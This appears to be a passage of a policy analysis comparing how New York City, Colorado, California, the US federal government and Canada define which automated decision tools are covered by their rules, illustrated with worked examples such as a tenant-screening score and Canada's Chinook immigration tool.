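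DCWP had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to 311, the city's information line, operators directed only three correctly. Poor directions may have discouraged some people, but most applicants would have had little to report. DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either.

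The small number of complaints matters more here than under many other laws. *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints and says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, so an employer could have been wrong about the definition for two years without anyone questioning it.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which included written enforcement procedures, staff training, better handling of complaints and more proactive reviews. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division is meant to help with complex investigations.

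WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously. However, much of its evidence of a tougher approach concerns pricing, subscriptions and customer service. It discusses the commissioner's subpoena power in connection with the city's consumer protection law, and it is less clear whether DCWP could use that power to obtain hiring records from an employer that has published no audit.

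The definition appears to be the same as in 2023. In August 2026, DCWP's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still referred readers to the 2021 law and the existing rule and mentioned no amendment. This is weak evidence, since the page also still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The New York City Council did pass a related measure, Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*. Its title indicates that it orders research into how these tools and other algorithms affect employees.

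More inspections would help with employers that ignore the law or publish defective audits, but would do less about an employer that has written its criteria so that another factor outweighs the score. To address that, DCWP would have to restore a meaning of "substantially assist" closer to the ordinary one, for example by adopting the Center for Democracy & Technology's proposal to cover any output that is "an important or significant factor" in the decision. This would cover more tools and leave employers less certain about which ones are covered, but it would also make it harder to avoid an audit by slightly changing the weights.

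### Mobley v. Workday

An applicant can challenge a hiring tool under discrimination law without showing that it belongs to any particular tier. Illinois, for example, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Derek Mobley, who applied for jobs at many companies that used Workday's software, alleges in *Mobley v. Workday* that the software's screening discriminated against him. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims. Workday praised New York's narrow definition in 2023, but that definition only determines who needs an audit and a notice, and it would not protect a vendor from such a claim.

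A score's written weight also matters much less when a claim concerns a tool's unequal effect on different groups. The main issues are then whether the tool disproportionately excludes a protected group and whether its use is sufficiently justified. In the earlier example, a company could not defeat the claim just by showing that the score had 30% of the weight and experience and education had 35% each.

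Discrimination law does not replace the audit duty, though. A tool that misreads everybody's CV equally badly may reject good applicants without discriminating against any group. Claims about unequal effects are also under political pressure. Mills reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing them conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. A plaintiff also needs evidence of whom the software rejected, which an applicant cannot gather alone. A published bias audit could provide some of that evidence, but only if the employer has accepted that Local Law 144 applies.

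## Colorado, California and the federal bill on how much influence is enough

New York City's legislators left "substantially assist" undefined, and a city agency then narrowed it by rule. Colorado's legislators and California's privacy regulator rewrote their own tests, and comparing the old and new wording shows which systems are no longer covered. The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act has kept a broad test through several versions, but Congress has never passed it.

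### Colorado's 2024 act

Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) as the first comprehensive state AI law. The act applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one.

Legislators defined "substantial factor" broadly. An AI output met the definition if it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". The definition expressly included any content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that somebody used as a basis for the decision. An output could therefore qualify even if other factors mattered more or it did not change the outcome in a particular case.

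The act had two main sets of exclusions. The first covered systems intended for a narrow procedural task or for detecting patterns in past decisions, and closely resembled part of the EU filter. The second listed everyday technologies, such as calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and anti-fraud software without facial recognition. A technology on this list lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

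### A law replaced before it took effect

In August 2025, legislators postponed the act's effective date from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Holland & Knight (2026), targeted the act as "excessive State regulation" and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The AI company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support.

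Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned at the time that xAI's pending case could delay it.

Federal pressure does not fully explain the change, because legislators had postponed the act months before the executive order. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about cost. Many people in the technology industry said the 2024 act would make companies avoid doing business in Colorado.

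Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the main duties that legislators dropped: risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and a general duty of reasonable care. Legislators also shortened the list of subjects the law covers, which no longer includes decisions about legal services, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

The new law still requires a company to tell people that it uses a covered tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the tool's role within thirty days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can request a human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

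These rights help people one at a time, after a refusal. An impact assessment would have required the company to look for problems across all its applicants, including people who never ask why they were refused.

### "Materially influence"

The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers a tool only if it is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count.

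The second condition is narrower than the 2024 test, which required only that an output could alter the outcome. A company could check that by looking at its procedures. To tell whether an output did affect the outcome, the company would have to know what its staff would have decided without the output.

In other respects the new law is broader. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, whether or not the technology is AI. Using logistic regression therefore doesn't exempt a lender, though it might in the EU. The law also applies to nonprofits, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that it has no exemption for small organisations.

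Industry groups considered the new test too broad. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology firms, asked the attorney general to narrow it by rule because it covered any "non-de minimis factor" that affected a decision.

### The tools that Colorado excludes

The 2026 law does not cover a tool if it falls outside the definition of automated decision-making technology, if the decision falls outside the definition of a consequential decision, or if the tool has too little influence on the decision.

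The definition of the technology leaves out:

- anti-malware, anti-virus, firewalls, and spam and robocall filters;
- calculators, databases, data storage and spell-checkers;
- spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning;
- networking, domain registration, and website loading, caching and hosting;
- tools that a person uses only to translate, summarize, draft, route, organize or present material for "human review of administrative processing";
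- chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, if an acceptable use policy also prohibits that use.

The definition of a consequential decision excludes routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage, advertising, search, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and money laundering checks. It also excludes narrow procedural tasks, but only if they neither generate an inference about a consumer nor materially influence the decision. This test is stricter than the 2024 act's, which required only that the developer intended the system for such a task.

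The exclusion for fraud tools, by contrast, became broader. Under the 2024 act, anti-fraud software lost its exclusion once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 exclusion for fraud prevention has no such condition. If software wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged and a landlord rejects him for that reason, the landlord can argue that the new law does not apply.

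Summarization tools may be the largest group that the law no longer covers. The 2024 definition included any AI-generated "content" about a consumer that served as a basis for the decision, which would cover most summaries of a person's file. The 2026 law excludes tools that only summarize, however much the summary affects the reader.

"Administrative processing" could mean handling applications in general, or it could mean only clerical work, in which case a summary that a landlord uses to choose tenants would not qualify. A separate exclusion covers summaries for human review only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision.

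The attorney general's department has proposed defining an "other inference" as any opinion, characterization or non-objective conclusion. Under that definition, "paid late in March and April" is information, while "unreliable payer" is an inference. The distinction is useful but does not cover omissions. A summary that reports the two late payments but leaves out the letter explaining them would contain no inference, because everything in it is factual.

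A landlord who sets up a general chatbot to screen tenants has configured it for a consequential decision, so the chatbot exclusion should no longer apply. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, said the developer should keep the exclusion in such a case if it did not share the customer's intention. He also wanted a general ban in the terms of service to be enough, without any duty to monitor use.

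### Two standards for a minor factor

Legislators allowed the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" by rule. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) put forward two ways to define a de minimis factor.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not "a substantial factor", which may be the case when independent information played a "significantly larger role".

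Standard 2 reuses the term "substantial factor" from the 2024 act but changes its meaning. Under the act, a substantial factor was anything that assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. Under Standard 2, the factor's weight relative to the other evidence also matters. An output that tips a close decision could therefore have been a substantial factor under the act but a de minimis one under Standard 2.

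According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the Chamber supported Standard 2 and the department adopted it in an interim draft of 6 October. Standard 2 is still broader than New York's test. The department's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), includes an example of a required disclosure for an employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. That tool should still meet Standard 2, because the interviews do not play a significantly larger role, but it would generally fall outside New York's law.

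Both standards came with a presumption that makes it easier to show material influence. The presumption applies if a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output:

- concerns the person the decision is about;
- reaches the decision-maker before or during the decision, or screens the information they receive;
- is consistent with the outcome.

The company can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 2, the relevant evidence is that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, reached an outcome consistent with it, and had the authority and knowledge to decide.

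Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy", because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good tool. He has a point. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 100 applicants. Without the tool, the manager would have refused 80 of them, but after seeing its recommendations she refuses those 80 and 15 more. The presumption applies to all 95 refusals, although the tool changed only 15.

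But nobody can identify those 15 from the files, and the company is better placed than the applicants to keep evidence of how it decided. The rebuttal also has the same weakness as the presumption. The 15 are probably borderline applicants whose files contain some reason for refusal. The manager read those files, had the authority to decide and reached a result consistent with what she read, so the company could rebut the presumption in the cases where the tool made the difference.

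Standard 1 listed a better kind of evidence, an independent judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. A dated note such as "refuse, income too low" shows that the later score did not cause the refusal. By Crenshaw's account, the interim draft also accepts "other contemporaneous evidence", so such a note should still help.

The Chamber wants to rely on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review, and to drop the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. It also wants to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. This makes sense for a rule such as "income must be three times the rent", which a person chose and anyone can check. It makes much less sense if the criterion is "score above 60" and a model produces the score, because the model's score then determines who passes.

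Consumer groups considered the rules too weak. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at the public hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", according to EPIC. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general to reconsider the rules and the short time for compliance.

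The department had not issued final rules by the hearing, and the Chamber expected them only shortly before 1 January. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by that date, but a rule on "materially influence" is optional. Without one, companies would have to interpret the statute's two conditions themselves.

Even with a clear rule, few people will check whether companies apply it correctly. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before he sues, if he considers a fix possible. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. He has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, so a landlord who sincerely but wrongly considers a score de minimis faces little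 risk of enforcement at first.

### California's move from assisting to replacing

The California Privacy Protection Agency replaced its broad initial test with a narrow one. Its November 2023 draft covered technology used to make or execute a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking", so nearly any score that a person consulted could have qualified.

In its 2024 drafts, the agency changed this to "substantially facilitate", meaning that a business uses the output as a "key factor" in a human decision. The new wording would still have covered a score that a reviewer treated as the main reason to refuse someone, but not one the reviewer only glanced at.

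The final rules, which the agency adopted in 2025, no longer cover decisions that technology only assists. The technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that "substantially replace" applies only if a business bases a significant decision on the output and no person is involved. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase, which would include a tool that does nine-tenths of the work and leaves the rest to a person.

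Human involvement requires a reviewer to understand the output and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant evidence, and have the power to decide differently. A manager who signs whatever the software recommends does not meet this test, so the rules still cover the decision.

The final rules no longer measure the tool's influence. They do not cover a tool if a trained manager analyses every file and has full authority to decide, even if she follows the score 99 times out of 100 and would have decided many of those cases differently without it. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the judges relied on what lenders actually did when a score was low.

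A reasonable argument for the Californian approach is that a regulator can check a reviewer's training, authority and access to the file much more easily than it can measure how much a score affected her judgment. A business that wants to avoid the rules must also put a competent person in charge, which may prevent mistakes. Colorado's presumption gives companies less reason to do this, because it applies to careful and careless reviewers alike until the company rebuts it.

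California imposes heavier duties than Colorado on businesses that use covered systems. From 1 January 2027, a business must explain, before it uses such a system, how the system works, what role people play and how someone can opt out. With some exceptions, it must then offer either an alternative process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will be too small to be covered, because the rules apply only to companies that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

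### The federal bill

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to require larger companies to assess the effects of their automated decisions. Its central term, "augmented critical decision process", means any process that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision. Critical decisions include those about housing, jobs, loans and health care.

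The bill covers assisted decisions because it defines an automated decision system as any system that uses computation, "the result of which serves as a basis for" a decision or judgment. The result need only be *a* basis, so a company cannot exempt its tool by adding other evidence or having an employee make the final decision. The bill treats the person and the software as a single "augmented" process.

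The bill has taken this approach from the start. The first version, in 2019, covered systems that make a decision or facilitate a human one. The 2022 version introduced the current term, and Senator Ron Wyden introduced the latest version in June 2025. If Congress does not pass it before the present session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The bill's broad definition is easier to defend than it would be in a law with stricter duties, because the bill mostly requires companies to study their systems and report to the commission, and it exempts many smaller companies. But it has no exclusion for tools that only summarize, so a company might have to assess many systems that have little effect on anyone.

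Congress has never passed the federal bill, so its definition has not gone through final negotiations or a lawsuit. The Colorado and California texts each went through at least one of these, and both became narrower.

### A tenant-screening score under each text

Suppose a property company with $60 million in annual revenue lets flats in Denver and Sacramento. It buys applicant scores from a screening firm that uses machine learning. When a man applies for a flat, the firm scores him 41 out of 100 and recommends refusal. His income is three times the rent and his last landlord recommends him, but he has two late payments and a disputed debt.

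A leasing manager signs the refusal. In one version, she reads only the score and the recommendation. In the other, she also studies the applicant's payslips, reference and payment history, and knows how to interpret the score. She would have accepted him on those records alone, but she refuses because of the low score.

| Text | She reads only the score | She also studies the file |
|---|---|---|
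| Colorado's 2024 act | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law, Standard 1 | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law, Standard 2 | Covered | Disputable |
| California's 2023 draft | Covered | Covered |
| California's 2024 drafts | Covered | Covered if the score was a key factor |
| California's final rules | Covered | Not covered |
| Federal bill | Covered | Covered |

All the texts cover the careless signature. They differ only when the manager does her job properly and the score still changes the result.

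Under Colorado's Standard 1, the company would have to show that the score had only a trivial effect or that the manager's judgment was independent of it. This should be difficult, since the score changed her mind. Under Standard 2, the company could argue that the payslips, the reference and the payment history played a significantly larger role than the score. The late payments and the debt are consistent with a refusal, so the company could well win unless the manager admits that the score changed her mind.

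The company would not need that argument in Sacramento. The manager understood the score, analysed it with the other evidence and had the authority to accept him, so the score did not "substantially replace" her decision.

The results change again if the company accepts him but asks for a deposit of two months' rent instead of one. Colorado's law covers less favourable terms if they are likely to limit a person's access to housing, and the department's August draft gives raised deposits as examples. California's rules apply to the "provision or denial" of housing, so a higher deposit may fall outside them even if software alone set it.

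If the screening firm sends a summary of his rental history with no score or recommendation, Colorado's 2024 act and the federal bill would still cover the summary when the manager bases her decision on it. Colorado's 2026 law probably would not. California's final rules would not cover the summary as long as the manager properly reviewed it with the rest of the file.

It is also not obvious which company has the duties in Denver, because the screening firm runs the model and the property company only receives the result. The Department of Law acknowledges that the 2026 law does not expressly address this arrangement. The department's August draft would define "deploy" as using a covered tool in a way that materially influences a decision, which would make the property company responsible. In SCHUFA, where the work was divided similarly, the CJEU placed duties on the agency that produced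 the score.

If Colorado's law covers the score, the August draft would require the company to tell the applicant his score, the main reasons for the refusal and the data behind them. He could also correct a wrong record and ask for a human review. Because housing is a basic need, the department would presume that a review is commercially reasonable.

In one of the department's examples, a property company does not renew a tenant's lease because a tool predicts that she is unlikely to pay rent. The tool's data did not show that investigations had cleared her of fault for some of her recorded rule violations. The reviewer must consider her evidence of this, since running the same tool again would repeat the mistake. If the company had successfully argued that the tool was a de minimis factor, she would have no right to that review under the law. She might still receive a notice under federal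 credit-reporting law if the company had used a consumer report.

### The case for the narrower tests

These redrafts are unusually direct evidence of boundary drift, because the manager uses the score the same way in every row of the table and only the legal text changes. In California, each version covered fewer assisted decisions than the one before. Colorado's legislators extended the law to simple statistical tools and removed an exemption for some small companies, but they also excluded more summaries and fraud tools.

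But the comparison does not show how many systems fell out of scope. Nobody lost a protection, because neither Colorado's 2024 act nor California's drafts took effect. Supporters of the new Colorado law can reasonably argue that a narrower law in force protects more people than a broader one that legislators keep postponing and a court may block.

Supporters also think the new law is better designed. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that it shifts attention from the technology to its outcomes. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls it "narrower and more operational" and contrasts it with treating "every AI-adjacent business tool" as high-risk. The last phrase exaggerates the 2024 act's reach, since the act had its own exclusions. But "capable of altering the outcome" was a very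 low threshold, and companies would have spent money assessing tools that rarely changed an outcome.

The argument is more convincing as a defense of the test's wording than of the legislators' decision to drop duties. They could have kept impact assessments for tools that score or rank people and excluded translation and scheduling tools. Instead, the applicant with a score of 41 must find out about the tool, ask for his data and request a review, probably while looking for somewhere else to live.

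Narrow rules in one state can also become an argument for narrower rules elsewhere. In its September comments, the Chamber complained that Colorado's definitions were broader than California's and asked for a presumption that businesses following California's rules also comply with Colorado's. Companies would benefit from consistent rules, but if each state copies the narrowest definition in use, the definitions will only get narrower.

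Colorado could make its test more reliable without covering more tools. The final rules could let a company rebut the presumption for a borderline refusal only if the manager had recorded a provisional decision before opening the score. The form would need one more field, and the attorney general could then compare the provisional decision with the final one.

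## Government agencies that classify their own systems in Canada and the United States

Colorado and California wrote their tests mainly for companies. The federal governments of Canada and the United States also have rules under which their agencies classify their own systems, much as providers do in the EU. An agency may have commissioned the system it classifies, and it uses the system on people who cannot take their visa or benefits application elsewhere.

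Canada's rules cover nearly any software that helps an official decide something about a person, and a questionnaire determines how strict the requirements are. The American rules reserve the stricter requirements for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for the federal government. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests".

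The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by leaving the final decision to an official or by using simple rules instead of machine learning.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of software that the directive covers and software that it doesn't. The directive covers software that scores a client, recommends a decision, matches data from several sources for an officer, or summarizes a client's information so that an officer can determine eligibility. It does not cover software that checks whether a form is complete, filters spam, or applies an age limit written in a regulation. Coverage depends mainly on whether the software does some of the reasoning that an official would otherwise do.

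Canada's test is much broader than the EU's. The European Commission's draft would exempt a summary of medical reports in a benefits case because the summary only prepares the assessment. Canada's directive covers the same summary because an official uses it to assess the claim.

The larger gaps in Canada come from the institutions and systems that the directive does not cover. It applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It excludes national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow the directive as far as they can for those systems. It also excludes systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 and have not significantly modified since. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American risk guidance to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems that the directive covers.

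### How the questionnaire sets the level

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts designing a system, and again before using it on real clients. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is in. The table gives the main duties in the directive's 2023 text. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, but higher levels still require more expert review and human involvement.

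| Level | Score | Notice to clients | Expert review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Software alone |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Yes | One expert | Software alone |
| III, high | 51–75% | Yes, plus published documentation | One expert | A person must make the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Yes, plus published documentation | Two experts | A person must make the final decision |

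Departments can publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The head of the department must also approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve Level IV systems.

The most important boundary is between Levels II and III, because systems at Level III and above cannot make decisions without human involvement. A department can move a system from Level III to Level II without changing what the system does, because it deducts 15% from the risk score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points.

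Suppose a department's tool for sorting visa applications scores 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. The department has consulted widely, kept good audit trails and protected applicants' privacy, so it earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, or 81%. The deduction lowers the risk score to about 81 points, or 48% of the maximum. The scoring rules imply that this lower figure sets the level, so the tool moves to Level II and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision.

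A reasonable argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for planning safeguards early. However, a good audit trail does not make a wrongly refused visa less serious for the applicant. The Secretariat could keep the deduction but apply it only to paperwork duties, so that it never removes the human decision-maker.

The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know an answer must "select the lowest score option". This is cautious on a question about safeguards, but on a question about risk, not knowing the answer lowers the score. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and a department that buys a finished product may know little about the data behind it. In the visa example, unknown answers worth 11 points would reduce the score from 95 to 84, just under half the maximum, even if the department had no safeguards.

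Some of the published assessments place systems at the lower levels. In one from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the deduction reduced the score from 54 to 46, and the system is at Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system assign it 30 points and Level I, so the department does not have to give notice, obtain an expert review or have a human make the decision.

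*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's public AI register, reports that the system looks for claims where recalculating the benefit would change nothing. Level I seems reasonable when the system is right, because the claimant loses nothing. But if it is wrong and staff skip the recalculation, she could miss money she is owed. Without a notice, she may never learn that software was involved.

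### Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built a tool called Chinook to process applications for temporary residence. It takes information from the department's case management system and displays it in a spreadsheet, so an officer can view many applications together instead of clicking through several screens for each one.

The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that Chinook also lets officers process applications in batches, flag those they consider high-risk or low-risk, and get help drafting refusal letters. The first version ran in Microsoft Excel, and some offices later used a web or cloud version. According to testimony that The Logic reported, the department initially developed Chinook without oversight from legal experts.

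IRCC maintains that Chinook uses no AI or advanced analytics for decision-making and has no built-in decision-making algorithm. An officer still reviews what the applicant submitted and makes the final decision. The department set out this position in briefing material for the House of Commons immigration committee, including *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) and *CIMM* (2024).

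Even if all of this is true, it does not place Chinook outside the directive, which covers non-AI software and software that only assists an officer. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* suggests that Chinook might be better understood as a decision-support tool. That description brings it closer to the directive, which regulates decision support.

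A better argument for excluding Chinook is that displaying information differently takes no judgment. If a spreadsheet shows exactly what the case system shows, but in columns instead of on separate screens, the officer does all the reasoning. The government's guide partly contradicts this, because under it a system partly automates a decision when it "provides information to an officer". But the guide's example is information from multiple sources, and IRCC describes Chinook as displaying information from one system.

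The function that helps officers write refusals is harder to exclude. Meurrens on Immigration, a Canadian immigration law site, quotes a message that officers see when they open Chinook. According to the message, the tool "does not replace reviewing documents", its refusal notes generator is for "general bona fide refusals", and officers should write their own note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons.

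Suppose an officer reads an application, decides that the applicant is unlikely to leave Canada when her visa expires, and uses the generator to write a paragraph saying so. The generator has saved the officer some typing. If another officer skims the spreadsheet, looks through the standard reasons and picks one that seems to fit, the generator has supplied part of the reasoning, but the paragraph in the file is the same.

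Time pressure makes the second case more likely. The law firm BCF's *AI at the service of Canadian immigration* (2024) reports that officers often have only a few minutes per application, with more than two million applications reportedly in process across all categories. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had properly reviewed it. The department replied that AI makes no final decisions and that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal.

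The timestamp is weak evidence on its own, because an officer could read the file in the morning and enter the decision and reasons together in the afternoon. A record of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would be much more informative. The department's reply is also weak, because an officer can make every final decision and still rely on a spreadsheet for most of what he knows about the applicant.

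The Federal Court considered Chinook in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), in which a man argued that the department had used AI, through Chinook, to refuse him a work permit. Justice Brown held that the court would judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had played a part. This is a sensible rule for a single refusal, because the quality of the reasons doesn't depend on who wrote them. But it does little to help an applicant find out how much the tool contributed, and a tool that generates standard refusal notes can make a hurried decision look better reasoned than it was. The ruling also doesn't address whether the department should have completed an impact assessment.

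If the department was already using Chinook before April 2020, the directive would apply only after a significant modification. Under the guide, upgrading how a system functions is significant, but moving it unchanged to a cloud server is not. Rebuilding an Excel workbook as a web tool could count as significant, depending on what the department changed.

IRCC does not avoid impact assessments in general. The Government of Canada's open data portal includes its assessment of a system that uses advanced analytics to sort visa applications from overseas. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) states that nobody had found the department in breach of the directive and that it had published more assessments than any other federal body. This is good evidence against wholesale evasion but weaker evidence about Chinook, because the department could assess every system it considers covered and still be wrong to exclude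 Chinook.

Ambiguous vocabulary makes classification harder. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, describes data matching for immigration applications as one of several "administrative tasks", evidently meaning clerical ones. Yet the government's guide lists data matching for an officer as an activity that the directive covers. If software mistakenly adds another person's refusal to an applicant's file, the officer may start with a false impression of the applicant.

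### 22 assessments and 409 systems

In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. The register covers more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, excluding AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell-checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das and colleagues give the exact number as 409.

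Published impact assessments are far fewer. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported 18 in April 2024, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 that August. Those 22 equal about 5% of the 409 systems in the register, but most of those systems never needed an assessment. The 22 were also counted fifteen months before the 409, so some later assessments are probably missing.

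Das and colleagues found that only 39% of the registered systems were in production, or about 160. Of all 409, 21.4% used personal information, or about 88. If systems in production were as likely as the others to use personal information, about 34 would do both:

409 × 0.39 × 0.214 ≈ 34.

Another 24.4% of entries did not specify their data. If all of those systems also used personal information, the figure would be about 73. The gap between 22 assessments and 34 to 73 systems is much smaller than the gap between 22 and 409.

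This range is only a rough guide to how many assessments are missing. Some of these systems, such as the Canada Revenue Agency's software for detecting fraudulent transactions, belong to bodies outside the directive. Others may predate April 2020 or may use personal information without affecting any decision about a client. The range also omits some systems that the directive covers, including rule-based software that would not appear in a register of AI and software used for decisions about businesses that involve no personal information.

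Individual entries show what is missing. Employment and Social Development Canada uses AI to highlight "essential details" for officers who review employers' requests to hire foreign workers. This probably needs an assessment under the guide's test, because the software selects what the officer notices first. The Canada Border Services Agency has a search tool that scores and ranks records to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The tool sounds consequential, but it might qualify for the national security exclusion or be too old for the directive to cover.

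The government could easily resolve such questions in the register. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa asks it to link each system to its impact assessment where one exists. This should be easy because, according to the OECD, the government compiled the register partly from those assessments. To explain why other systems have no assessment, each department would also need to state whether the directive applies and, if not, which exclusion it relies on.

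The second version of the register could still add this. Officials were drafting it in June, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* sets a deadline of the end of 2026. Das and colleagues would also want it to describe how staff use a system's output. They found that entries rarely explain how departments train staff to interpret results or how much discretion officials keep. These details also matter for classification, because a ranking that an officer checks against the full file has a different role from one that determines which files the officer opens.

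### The American "principal basis" test

The US government also changed its category boundary in 2025, though less than one might expect from the change of administration. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued its first binding rules on agencies' AI in March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

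According to the consultancy ML Strategies, AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on a specific person or organisation. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the minimum practices, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the system.

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced this memo with M-25-21. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and kept much of the procedure. The new memo also kept the phrase "a principal basis". The tone changed, however, and the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes agencies' Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

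For high-impact AI, OMB requires agencies to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they had met these requirements.

The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. If an official decides on a housing loan by giving about equal weight to an AI risk score, the applicant's income and an inspection of the house, all three could be principal bases. Under New York City's hiring rule, by contrast, a score with the same weight as other criteria usually falls outside the law.

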